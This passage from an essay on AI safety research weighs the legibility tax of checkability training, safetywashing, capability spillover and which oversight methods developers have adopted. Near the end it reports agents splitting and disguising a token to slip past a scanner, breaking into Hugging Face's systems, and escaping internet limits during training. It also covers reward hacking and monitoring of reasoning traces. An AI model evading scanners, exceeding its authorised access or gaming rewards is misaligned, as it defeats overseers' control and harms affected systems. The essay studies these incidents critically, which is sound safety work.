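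| What the model writes | Reward for correctness alone | Reward for correctness and checkability |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 57.0% | 22.3% |
| Free reasoning, then a proof | Not tested | Not tested |

The gap in the bottom row would be the legibility tax for a model that can think freely first. If that gap were small, most of the 35-point loss in the top row would have come from requiring the same text to both solve the problem and be legible. Both bottom cells are necessary because a model rewarded only for correctness might also improve with more room to reason. The 56.9% that the solver and translator achieved together doesn't belong in either cell because it came from two models.

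The stopping rule may have mattered too. Kim and Lee ended the ordinary game at round 4 but ran their own method for eight rounds. They also saw the helpful prover's accuracy start to fall partway through a round. A prover saved at its peak might have scored better than 22.3%.

### Turning lost accuracy into computing power

How much a loss of 5 percentage points matters depends on the test. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposed measuring the tax in extra inference compute, which is easier to compare and to price. If the aligned model needs *T*% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is *T*%.

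A simple way to use the extra computing is *best-of-n*, in which the model answers the same question *n* times and a selector picks the best answer. In Leike's first example, a model always needs best-of-2, so it does twice the work and the tax is 100%.

His second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, for which he calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. But out of 100 tasks, 90 take one sample each and 10 take four each, for a total of 130 samples. The unaligned model takes 100, so the tax is 30%. It is 40% only if the model attempts all 100 tasks once, discards its attempts at the 10 hard ones, and then makes four new attempts at each of those. That could happen if nobody can tell which tasks are hard until the first attempt fails, though discarding that attempt instead of keeping it as one of the four would be wasteful. The 30% figure is also consistent with his first example,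 which counts only the additional sample.

A tax in this form is easy to put into a budget. Leike imagines a new AI system whose alignment work, done by AI without any tax, would cost 1% as much as developing the system. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well accept.

The legibility tax can be converted in the same way under two generous assumptions. The samples must be independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and the selector must always find a correct answer if there is one. A model with accuracy *p* then fails on all *n* samples with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the system's accuracy is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

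| Samples | OpenAI's checkable model | Kim and Lee's ordinary prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 63.6% |

OpenAI's model needs two samples to exceed its baseline's 80%, a tax of 100% in extra computing. Kim and Lee's prover needs four to exceed its baseline's 57.0%, a tax of 300%. The prover lost 35 points, less than twice the 20 that OpenAI's model lost, but recovering them takes three times as much extra computing.

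Even in this ideal case, the answer depends on the procedure. A perfect selector could check each sample as it arrives and stop at the first correct one. Each of OpenAI's samples succeeds with probability 0.6, so solving 80 of 100 problems would take about 80 ÷ 0.6 = 133 samples, a tax of 33%. For Kim and Lee's prover, the same calculation gives 57.0 ÷ 0.223 = 256 samples, a tax of 156%.

### Why the real cost is higher

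Repeated samples from one model are far from independent, because a model that misinterprets a problem tends to do so every time. Kirchner and colleagues found that the 128 samples were either all correct or all incorrect on about a third of the test problems in each round.

Suppose a model can never solve 30% of problems and solves each of the rest six times out of seven (again, invented numbers). Its accuracy is 60%, the same as the checkable model's. With two samples and perfect selection, it reaches only 69%, not 84%, and more samples can't raise it above 70%. Under Leike's definition, the tax of reaching 80% this way would be infinite.

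Real selectors also make mistakes, and extra samples give them more chances to pick a convincing wrong answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves how badly this can go by constructing a worst case, in which a flawed scorer gives the same top score to a group of answers, only some of which are good. The scores don't show which ones are good, so for any selection rule there is a version of the case in which it picks the good answers least often. Although the case was built for the proof, it shows that a cleverer selection rule can't make up for information the scorer lacks.

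Checkability training should make it easier to select a correct solution from several samples, since it produces a verifier and solutions that the verifier can judge. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by having each round's verifier score equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from that round's helpful prover. The highest-scoring solution was more often correct in later rounds. The checkable model may therefore recover more accuracy from repeated sampling than a model with unreadable solutions would. Its solutions may also be shorter than the baseline's, in which case generating the same number would take less compute.

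The baseline can use best-of-n as well. With two independent samples and perfect selection, a model that succeeds 80% of the time reaches 96%. Leike's conversion measures how much extra compute a model needs to match a rival that uses no extra compute. If the rival has the same compute available, it is fairer to let both models use it and report the remaining gap.

### A geometric definition of the tax

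Leike's method requires a developer to train the aligned model before measuring its tax. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) points out that researchers usually just report a drop in test scores, and proposes a mathematical definition, based on a model's internal activity, that might predict the tax in advance.

At each layer, a language model represents its input as thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes the model more capable at some task. The angle between these directions is *α*. Training can move the point at most a distance *B*, because developers penalise large departures from the starting model.

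If training changes capability by Δ*C*, the largest possible gain in safety is

Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos *α* + sin *α* √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

When the safety and capability directions are at right angles, training can make the model safer without affecting its capability. At other angles, moving towards safety also raises or lowers capability. Young defines the *tax rate* for a single capability as cos² *α*, where *α* is the angle between the two directions. For several capabilities, the tax rate is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space the capability directions span.

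Squaring removes the sign, so the rate can't distinguish a cost from a benefit. The table shows what happens to capability if training moves a model one unit straight towards safety:

| Angle | Young's tax rate | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 |

The tax rate is 1 at both 180° and 0°. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, which is true only at 180°. At 0°, the equation reduces to Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so safety and capability rise together. A method like that would receive the worst possible score, even though developers would welcome it.

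The rate measures how much safety a developer gives up by insisting that capability stay exactly the same. At either 60° or 120°, the most safety available under that constraint is *B* √(1 − 0.25), or 87% of the maximum. But few developers would object to a rise in capability, so at 60° they could take the full gain in safety without losing any capability. Young discusses cases in which improving a capability also improves safety, calling them a negative tax, and the equation for Δ*S* handles them correctly. Reporting cos *α* for each capability, without squaring it, would fix most of the problem.

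The definition depends on several assumptions. Safety and capability have to correspond to straight directions, and researchers have found some evidence of this in simple cases such as refusing requests. The changes from training have to be small, since larger ones could rotate the directions. Young also averages over all inputs, so the theory doesn't cover deliberate attacks on a model. Finally, the theory takes the safety direction as given, although deciding what counts as safe may be the harder problem.

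Researchers could test the theory's prediction that part of the tax rate will shrink as models grow and the rest will remain. Some overlap between safety and a capability arises only because the model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, and this is the part that should shrink. Under the simplest version of Young's assumptions, it is about the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions, so 40 capabilities in 4,000 dimensions would add about 0.01. The rest comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation whatever the size of the model.

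Young reports no experiments. Young shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, but doesn't count this as evidence for it, because many other theories would fit them too. It is also doubtful whether the theory covers the legibility tax. Much of OpenAI's loss may have come from making one text serve two purposes, which has little to do with angles between directions inside the model. Young also measures the change in capability from the model before safety training, so a checkable model that improved less than it could have would still count as a gain.

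### What a convincing measurement would need

No experiment so far comes close to settling how large the legibility tax is. One that did would need at least the following:

1. Train two models from the same starting point and change only the reward. State the total computing for each, including any verifiers, and try the same number of settings for both.
2. Let both models reason in a scratch space that the checkability reward ignores, then write a solution. Compare them at several token budgets.
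3. Choose the stopping rule before training starts. Save many versions of each model, and plot accuracy against legibility for all of them.
4. Measure accuracy on new problems, with answers or tests that neither model could have influenced. Repeat the training several times, as Farquhar and colleagues did with ten runs of each method. Even a single score near 57% on Kim and Lee's 1,024 test problems has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.
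5. Measure legibility with human judges who have to decide whether solutions are right.

The last requirement is the one researchers most often skip or replace with something easier. Roytburg and colleagues use shortness as one of their measures of legibility. They calculate it as one divided by the length of the trace, so a trace half as long scores twice as high. Kim and Lee's translation of the library problem would score well on this measure because it left out the addition a reader needed to see.

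Asking people for their opinion is better, but still not enough. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four studies in which participants rated different kinds of reasoning trace. They rated raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 as less interpretable than summaries or later explanations of the same traces. But a wrong solution can still get a high rating, because these ratings show how easy a text is to follow.

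*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) set a more useful task. Participants saw some correct traces and some with an inserted error, and had to flag any error and identify its type. This tests whether a reader has found the actual flaw or is just suspicious. But the study had only 50 participants, all recruited through class announcements at the researchers' own institution. Each did the error task on just one problem, presented in six different ways, so what they noticed in one version could have helped them with the next.

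OpenAI's test with contractors is much larger and remains the best design to copy, with some changes. Kirchner and colleagues used only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and the problems chosen this way for a more accurate model were probably harder. Some of the contractors' difficulty with the baseline may therefore have come from the problems rather than the writing. A new study should have people judge both models on the same problems, without knowing which model wrote each solution.

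It should also report how often judges accept correct solutions separately from how often they accept wrong ones, since accepting a wrong solution is usually more dangerous for an overseer than rejecting a correct one. The wrong solutions should include some from a model trained to mislead. OpenAI paid its contractors for completing the work and didn't tell them whether their judgments were right, so paying for accuracy might make judges check more carefully. The problems should be too hard for the judges to solve unaided in the time they have, but easy enough that they can follow a good solution. If the problems are easier than that, judges can work out the answer themselves and ignore the explanation.

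## Whether a measured cost means little help to capability

If researchers find that an oversight method makes models less accurate, they might also infer that research on the method will do little to speed up AI development.

The strongest form of the argument is that a developer who only wants accuracy will train for correctness, since OpenAI's checkable model was right 60% of the time and its correctness-only baseline 80%. Publishing a somewhat better version of checkability training won't change that choice unless its accuracy exceeds 80%. The research still teaches people something about overseeing models, so it should advance safety more than capability. Researchers can also check a test score, which is easier than predicting what others will do with their work.

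### Capability externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a more intelligent model may have fewer accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They call it a *capabilities externality* when research meant to improve safety also makes models more capable in general.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that a method that makes a model safer without changing its capability is a clear improvement, but that one that also makes it more capable is not, because the added capability might help or harm safety. They advise researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety score, then whether it can be used to raise general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. They also suggest working on the parts of a goal that don't raise capability. For example, making a model more truthful can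 mean making it more accurate, better at judging its own uncertainty, or more honest, and they recommend concentrating on the last two. Kim and Lee's separation of checkability from correctness follows a similar logic.

But in the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to make safety features less costly, because future developers will weigh costs against benefits when they decide which ones to include. The low-spillover argument goes further than they do by treating a loss of capability as a form of protection.

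Their second measurement is also broader than a legibility tax because it covers whether anyone could use the method to increase capability. A lower score in an oversight experiment shows only how the method affected performance when researchers used it for oversight.

The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's checkability training looks like pure capability research when compared with the starting model, since it raised accuracy without making solutions easier to check, but it looks like safety research when compared with the model trained only for correctness. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety more than would have happened by default. That favours comparing it with the correctness-only model, since a developer would probably have trained for correctness otherwise.

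### Safety scores that rise with capability

Hendrycks also co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. Its title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the *first principal component*, PC₁, which is the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. The capability score of model *i* is

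capability score = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Finally, they compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability score, using *Spearman's correlation*. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping the second and third would lower it from 100% to 90%. These are some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

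| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations, rated for what people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
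| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark in the top half of the table behaves much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks behave this way.

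QuALITY and GPQA matter most here because researchers often use them to test scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of raising capability. I think this goes beyond their evidence, because they compared models rather than methods. The Brier score, one measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy (calibration), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but they accept that it may still be a good way to compare calibration techniques on a single model. Similarly, an oversight experiment could use one model and measure how often a judge catches its mistakes on GPQA. Ren and colleagues argue, however, that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

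The sample also includes only 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier. With so few models, the true figure for GPQA could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 90%.

Legibility seems to be distinct from capability. Roytburg and colleagues found that traces from more accurate models tended to help weaker readers less. OpenAI's contractors judged a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so a more accurate model got no automatic advantage. But methods that improve scores on a benchmark can raise capability even if the benchmark measures something else. So neither a low correlation with capability nor a measured tax establishes that research on a method adds little to capability.

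### When a method with a tax still adds capability

A method can have a tax and still make a model much better. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary prover-verifier game raised accuracy by 12.7 points over the starting model, but accuracy was still 34.7 points lower than with correctness-only training.

Whether the 12.7 points count as spillover depends on the developer's alternatives. In this experiment they don't count, because correctness-only training used the same kind of problems with known answers, needed no verifier and worked far better. No developer looking for accuracy would have chosen the game.

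Correctness-only training, the better alternative, needs an answer key, and many valuable tasks don't have one. Kirchner and colleagues would like to extend checkability training to problems without trusted answers, where the verifier might have to rely on signs such as whether the model keeps reaching the same answer. If this worked, checkability training might be the best way to make models more capable on those problems, despite its legibility tax in school mathematics.

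Ren and colleagues describe a more general version of this worry, in which scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work. The argument is that developers now improve models partly with human judgments, which will no longer be good enough once models are much better than people at a task. Further progress will then require a way to supervise superhuman work, which is the problem oversight researchers are already trying to solve. Ren and colleagues list this among intuitive arguments they consider unreliable, and their correlations don't test it. But if it is right, how much a method lowers performance today is a poor guide to its value to developers in a few years.

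A method can lower some capabilities and still make a model much more useful. Early versions of InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on public tests, but people preferred InstructGPT's answers, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in a similar way. A prediction of little spillover based on the reading-comprehension scores would have been badly wrong. This is the best counterexample to the low-spillover argument because it involves a real product rather than a possibility.

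### By-products and borrowed ideas

Developers can benefit from part of a method without adopting all of it. Checkability training, for example, also produces a verifier that is hard to fool, which they could use to train a model whose solutions nobody can read.

Developers who train models on human feedback often use a *reward model*, which predicts what people would approve of. If training continues too long, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes and gets worse at the task. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall below 20% in later rounds, because the verifier had become harder to exploit. Larger verifiers also produced provers with higher peak accuracy.

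A reward model with the same resistance could let a developer train for longer before things go wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much this would help, because Kirchner and colleagues didn't use the finished verifiers to train a new model for accuracy and compare it with one trained by the usual methods. It would help little in school mathematics, where a program can already check answers against a key. The sneaky prover might also be useful if its flawed solutions helped train models to find bugs in a developer's own code.

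Ideas can spread without the part that lowered performance. For example, researchers who use decomposition to improve performance keep the sub-questions but drop the isolation that made factored decomposition perform worse. They may not have taken the idea from oversight research, since splitting up a problem is an obvious thing to try. Ren and colleagues observe that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for feedback on individual reasoning steps and for work on improving mathematics scores.

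Whether a method has spillover also depends on how capability is defined. *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes between the range of things a system can do and how well it does what the people it acts for want. Any oversight method that works is likely to improve the second. A company might prefer a checkable model that is right 60% of the time to an uncheckable one that is right 80% of the time if mistakes are expensive and its staff can catch them. The method would then bring the developer revenue without raising any test score, and some of that revenue might pay for stronger models. This effect wouldn't show up in Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements, which cover only general capability.

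### What happens when researchers remove the tax

If the cost protects against spillover into capability, research that removes the cost also removes the protection. Less than two years after OpenAI reported the legibility tax, Kim and Lee's translator had almost eliminated it in a small experiment. A large measured cost may therefore come from one training setup and may not last.

By this argument, researchers would have to leave the tax in place to keep the protection. That is odd, because most people who study the tax want to reduce it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika specifically ask them to.

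However, removing a tax doesn't in itself add capability. Kim and Lee's solver and translator together were no more accurate than the solver alone, so a developer who only wants accuracy still has no reason to add the translator. A method with no tax can therefore have as little spillover as one with a large tax. A method advances accuracy only if it, or something taken from it, beats the best alternative, and how far it falls short hardly matters.

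A tax can also disappear as models grow. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Anthropic's 2022 work on training assistants with human feedback, which found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability when trained this way. In larger models, alignment training was compatible with specialised skills such as coding. Kim and Lee's prover had 7 billion parameters. Their experiment used a different method, so the threshold may not apply, but it is risky to assume that a cost measured at that size would persist in a frontier model.

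### What a cost still prevents

Developers are less likely to adopt a method unchanged to improve capability if it lowers performance. Someone first has to notice that part of it is useful, separate that part from the rest, and show that it works at scale. This takes time and may never happen, particularly if other ideas look more promising.

Some oversight methods also produce little that developers can reuse. A developer doesn't get a new verifier or new training data by running a smaller model for longer because its reasoning is easier to monitor, or by deciding not to reward reasoning traces. Publishing either policy seems unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model, so the low-spillover argument is most convincing for constraints like these. But that is because they produce nothing developers can use elsewhere, which would be just as true if they never lowered performance.

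MONA is a less clear case. It is also a constraint, but in DeepMind's programming task it produced better code than ordinary training did. A developer whose agents keep finding exploits might adopt it just to get better code.

Another reply is that any spillover from oversight research is small compared with the effect of computing power. Ren and colleagues found a 96.5% correlation between training compute and capability among the base models they studied, which hadn't yet been trained as assistants. This suggests that developers get most of their progress from scale rather than from better techniques. I wouldn't put much weight on this correlation, because the models' compute varied so widely that even a technique that doubled the value of each unit of compute would barely change their ranking.

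### The case for methods with a negative tax

If a low score doesn't guarantee low spillover, researchers might do better to look for methods that improve safety and capability together than to try to avoid spillover. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted on LessWrong in September 2024, argues for this approach. Companies have enormous financial incentives to build more capable AI, so even those that don't care about safety would have a reason to adopt a safety method that also improves their models. A method that merely has no downsides wouldn't give them that reason. In the best case, a method that improves both would help so much that no company could compete without it.

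*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the probability of an AI catastrophe) gives some support to this position. It suggests that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious developers partly resist the same pressure because of their leaders' values. A method that lowers AI performance might then slow down only the developers who were already careful.

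The negative-tax post's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. The post credits it with making models less toxic and more useful, and notes that the leading developers all adopted it. Its other examples are weaker. The post cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability, but a commenter points out that OpenAI's public documents don't state whether o1 was trained this way. Another example is hoped-for AI designs that would take other agents' interests into account as people do, which the post describes as speculative.

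The post also describes a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers with grant funding. They generally disagreed with the statement that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities, and they expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than they were. Another commenter notes that "some probability" could be tiny, so people could reject this statement and still be very wary of spillover. The survey shows that few of these researchers hold the most extreme view, but it doesn't show that they want a negative tax.

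Commenters raised several deeper objections:

- *The comparison is unfair.* The post compares GPT-4 with the version that existed before alignment training. But that training was also meant to make the model useful, so the gain in usefulness doesn't show that alignment helped. A better baseline would be the same model trained only to be helpful, and one commenter expects that it would be more capable. This is the same problem as measuring the legibility tax from the starting model.
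- *The tax depends on how people use a technique.* A developer can have an agent predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Checking whether it is also ethical takes slightly longer, so using the technique for alignment has a small positive tax.
- *A useful method may not make safe AI easier to build.* Alignment work could improve today's products while the easiest safe AGI remained much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The post's defenders accept this in their replies.
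- *Human feedback may hide failures.* It trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, and any harm that they can't recognise remains. The reply is that current models would be more dangerous without it, because they would explain how to make weapons to anyone who asked.

The last objection is the most relevant to oversight. If developers adopt a method because it pleases users, it may improve only what people can see. Checkability training is meant to make more of a model's mistakes visible, and users might not reward that in the same way.

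Methods with a negative tax are also the most open to safetywashing. MT-Bench scores rise with capability, so a model can look better aligned just because it is more capable. To show that such a method improves safety, researchers would need to compare a model trained with it to an equally capable model trained without it. The post acknowledges this danger and doesn't support pushing ahead with capability work while no robust method of this kind exists. I find its argument about adoption persuasive, but its examples don't show that safety caused the capability gains.

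### What researchers would have to measure

To show that a method which lowers performance also does little to advance capability, researchers would have to try using it to build more capable models. For checkability training, they could use the verifier from the final round to train a new model only for accuracy, not readability. They would then compare that model with one trained against an ordinary reward model, using the same answer keys and amount of computing power. The comparison would be most informative on problems whose answers weren't used to train either the verifier or the reward model, since developers would have most use for a good verifier there.

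Researchers should also test the method without the part that lowers performance, as Kim and Lee in effect did when they separated solving from explaining. If what remains improves on the best existing training, the original tax was misleading. Researchers would need to repeat all these tests at several model sizes and measure other abilities. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee measured accuracy only on school mathematics, so we can't tell from their results whether the training made models better or worse at other tasks, such as programming.

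These experiments would show how much a method can improve capability, but whether to publish it also depends on what developers will do with it. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* proposes dividing the expected benefit to alignment by the expected harm from faster capability progress. This ratio can favour the worse project. Suppose one project adds 2 units of safety and speeds up AI by 0.1 months, while another adds 12 units and speeds it up by a month (the units are invented for illustration). The smaller project has the higher ratio, 20 to 12, but which one is better depends on how much safety each month of acceleration undoes. If it undoes 5 units, the smaller project is worth 1.5 units overall and the larger one 7. If it undoes 15, the smaller project is worth 0.5 and the larger one does net harm.

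Much of the disagreement about spillover depends on that exchange rate, which no benchmark can measure. The same post concedes that hard numbers are essentially impossible to get, and warns that researchers' intuitions about their own important ideas are rarely honest. People other than the inventors should therefore make the estimates. They could start with past cases such as training on human feedback, and ask how much longer developers would have taken to adopt it if safety researchers hadn't worked on it.

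## What AI developers have adopted

Some AI developers have adopted oversight methods despite their drawbacks. This contradicts the claim that none do, which would make research on such methods pointless even if it did little to advance capability. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward that had slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model, and in 2026 OpenAI delayed its most capable models and spent heavily on monitoring them. But no developer appears to have announced that it trains a released model to write solutions a weaker model can check.

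Adoption can mean that a developer uses a method in a model it releases, uses it only inside the company, or has only published an experiment with it. An experiment shows that some of the company's researchers thought the method was worth testing, which is much weaker evidence than use in a product.

### What public documents can show

Developers describe their practices mainly in system cards, research posts and *safety frameworks*, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. These documents usually contain far more about safety tests than about training. The GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, has only three short paragraphs on data and training. In them, OpenAI explains that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It doesn't explain which rewards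 it uses, so readers can't tell from this section whether it rewarded Astra for checkable solutions.

A developer may be using a method that its system cards never mention, and it has a commercial reason not to disclose training methods that work well.

Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI's training. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, giving them access to materials such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access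 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

### The public record so far

The table gives the furthest use of each method that developers or researchers have made public. Any of them could be in wider use.

| Method | Furthest publicly known use |
|---|---|
| Checkability training | Published experiment (OpenAI, 2024) |
| Factored decomposition | Published experiment (Anthropic, 2023) |
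| MONA | Published experiment (Google DeepMind, 2025) |
| REMUL's listener reward | Published experiment (two universities and Cisco, 2026) |
| Lean proofs | Internal use, for some of OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 |
| Language-consistency reward | Released model (DeepSeek-R1, 2025) |
| Keeping graders away from reasoning traces | Released models (OpenAI and apparently Anthropic, both with lapses) |
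| Monitoring reasoning traces | Released models (OpenAI) |

DeepSeek's language reward is the clearest case of a developer keeping a legibility method after measuring a loss in performance. But the loss was small, and DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable output. OpenAI also benefited from its Lean proofs, since mathematicians are more likely to believe a surprising result if Lean's kernel has checked it.

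It is harder to say why developers do not seem to have adopted the methods in the top half of the table. Checkability training lost half the gain in accuracy, which is a plausible reason. However, it also needs problems with known answers, and a developer with an answer key can already tell which solutions are right. Factored decomposition may have become outdated when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

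Google DeepMind's researchers advised developers in January 2025 not to use their MONA method yet, because they thought people could still catch most reward hacking. So the lack of any announced use since then doesn't show that developers avoided MONA because it lowers performance.

The case for MONA has since become stronger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome, which is the kind of behaviour MONA is meant to prevent. OpenAI paused the model's internal use,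 wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It didn't describe any MONA-like change to how later rewards affect earlier actions.

The model had written openly, in its reasoning traces and comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. Developers therefore have a practical reason to want traces they can read.

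### Keeping graders away from the trace

A *grader* is the program or model that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Rewarding reasoning traces can make them less informative, so some developers let the grader see only the model's actions and answers.

OpenAI's version of this rule dates back to its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI hid the model's reasoning traces mainly to protect them from supervision, and secondarily to stop competitors from training models on them. He adds that OpenAI has since tried to avoid supervising the reasoning process. This is the company's own account, written two years later.

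In September 2026, OpenAI began to present such practices as standards for frontier training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment of the finished model, and OpenAI expects them to change.

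A developer that follows this rule strictly can't use DeepSeek's language reward or REMUL, because both reward the reasoning trace. If OpenAI doesn't use methods like these, it may be because it considers them unsafe rather than because they lower performance too much. Checkability training is compatible with the rule if the model reasons separately and the verifier sees only the finished solution. MONA is also compatible if the overseer approves actions without seeing the reasoning behind them.

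The rule is also becoming harder to follow. Pachocki explains that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, so the boundary between the reasoning it leaves alone and the behaviour it trains is less clear than it was with o1-preview.

### When graders saw traces by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they accidentally let graders see reasoning traces during some training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed traces from Opus 4.6 in far fewer training episodes, and Redwood Research argues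 that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing it.

OpenAI investigated its own lapse and concluded that it was unlikely to have had much effect on monitorability. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, broadly agrees. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

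These lapses mean that a developer's stated policy is not enough evidence of what happened in training. They also suggest that the rule has a development tax, because someone has to check every part of a large and changing training system for places where a grader might see the traces. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how much work this takes.

Such exposure may teach a model to control what its trace reveals, but how much harm it does is uncertain. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study that gave more than 13 frontier models instructions about their traces, such as avoiding a particular word. DeepSeek-R1 followed the instructions least often, 0.1% of the time, even though DeepSeek had deliberately rewarded its traces for language and safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed them most often, 36.1% of the time. R1's training doesn't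 seem to have taught it this kind of control, but the models differ in too many ways for the study to show that grading traces is harmless.

OpenAI has included this measurement in its system cards since March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 0.3% for long traces. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though it had much greater control over its traces.

### Costs that OpenAI accepted in 2026

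OpenAI has made much larger sacrifices for other kinds of safety work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

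The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It also required stronger isolation for research programs that execute model-written code. It says this requirement caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for the cost.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system for frontier training and evaluation adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But customers can't see most of this overhead, and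 the 20% applies only to the compute that OpenAI monitors, not to its whole budget.

Another pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow down releases.

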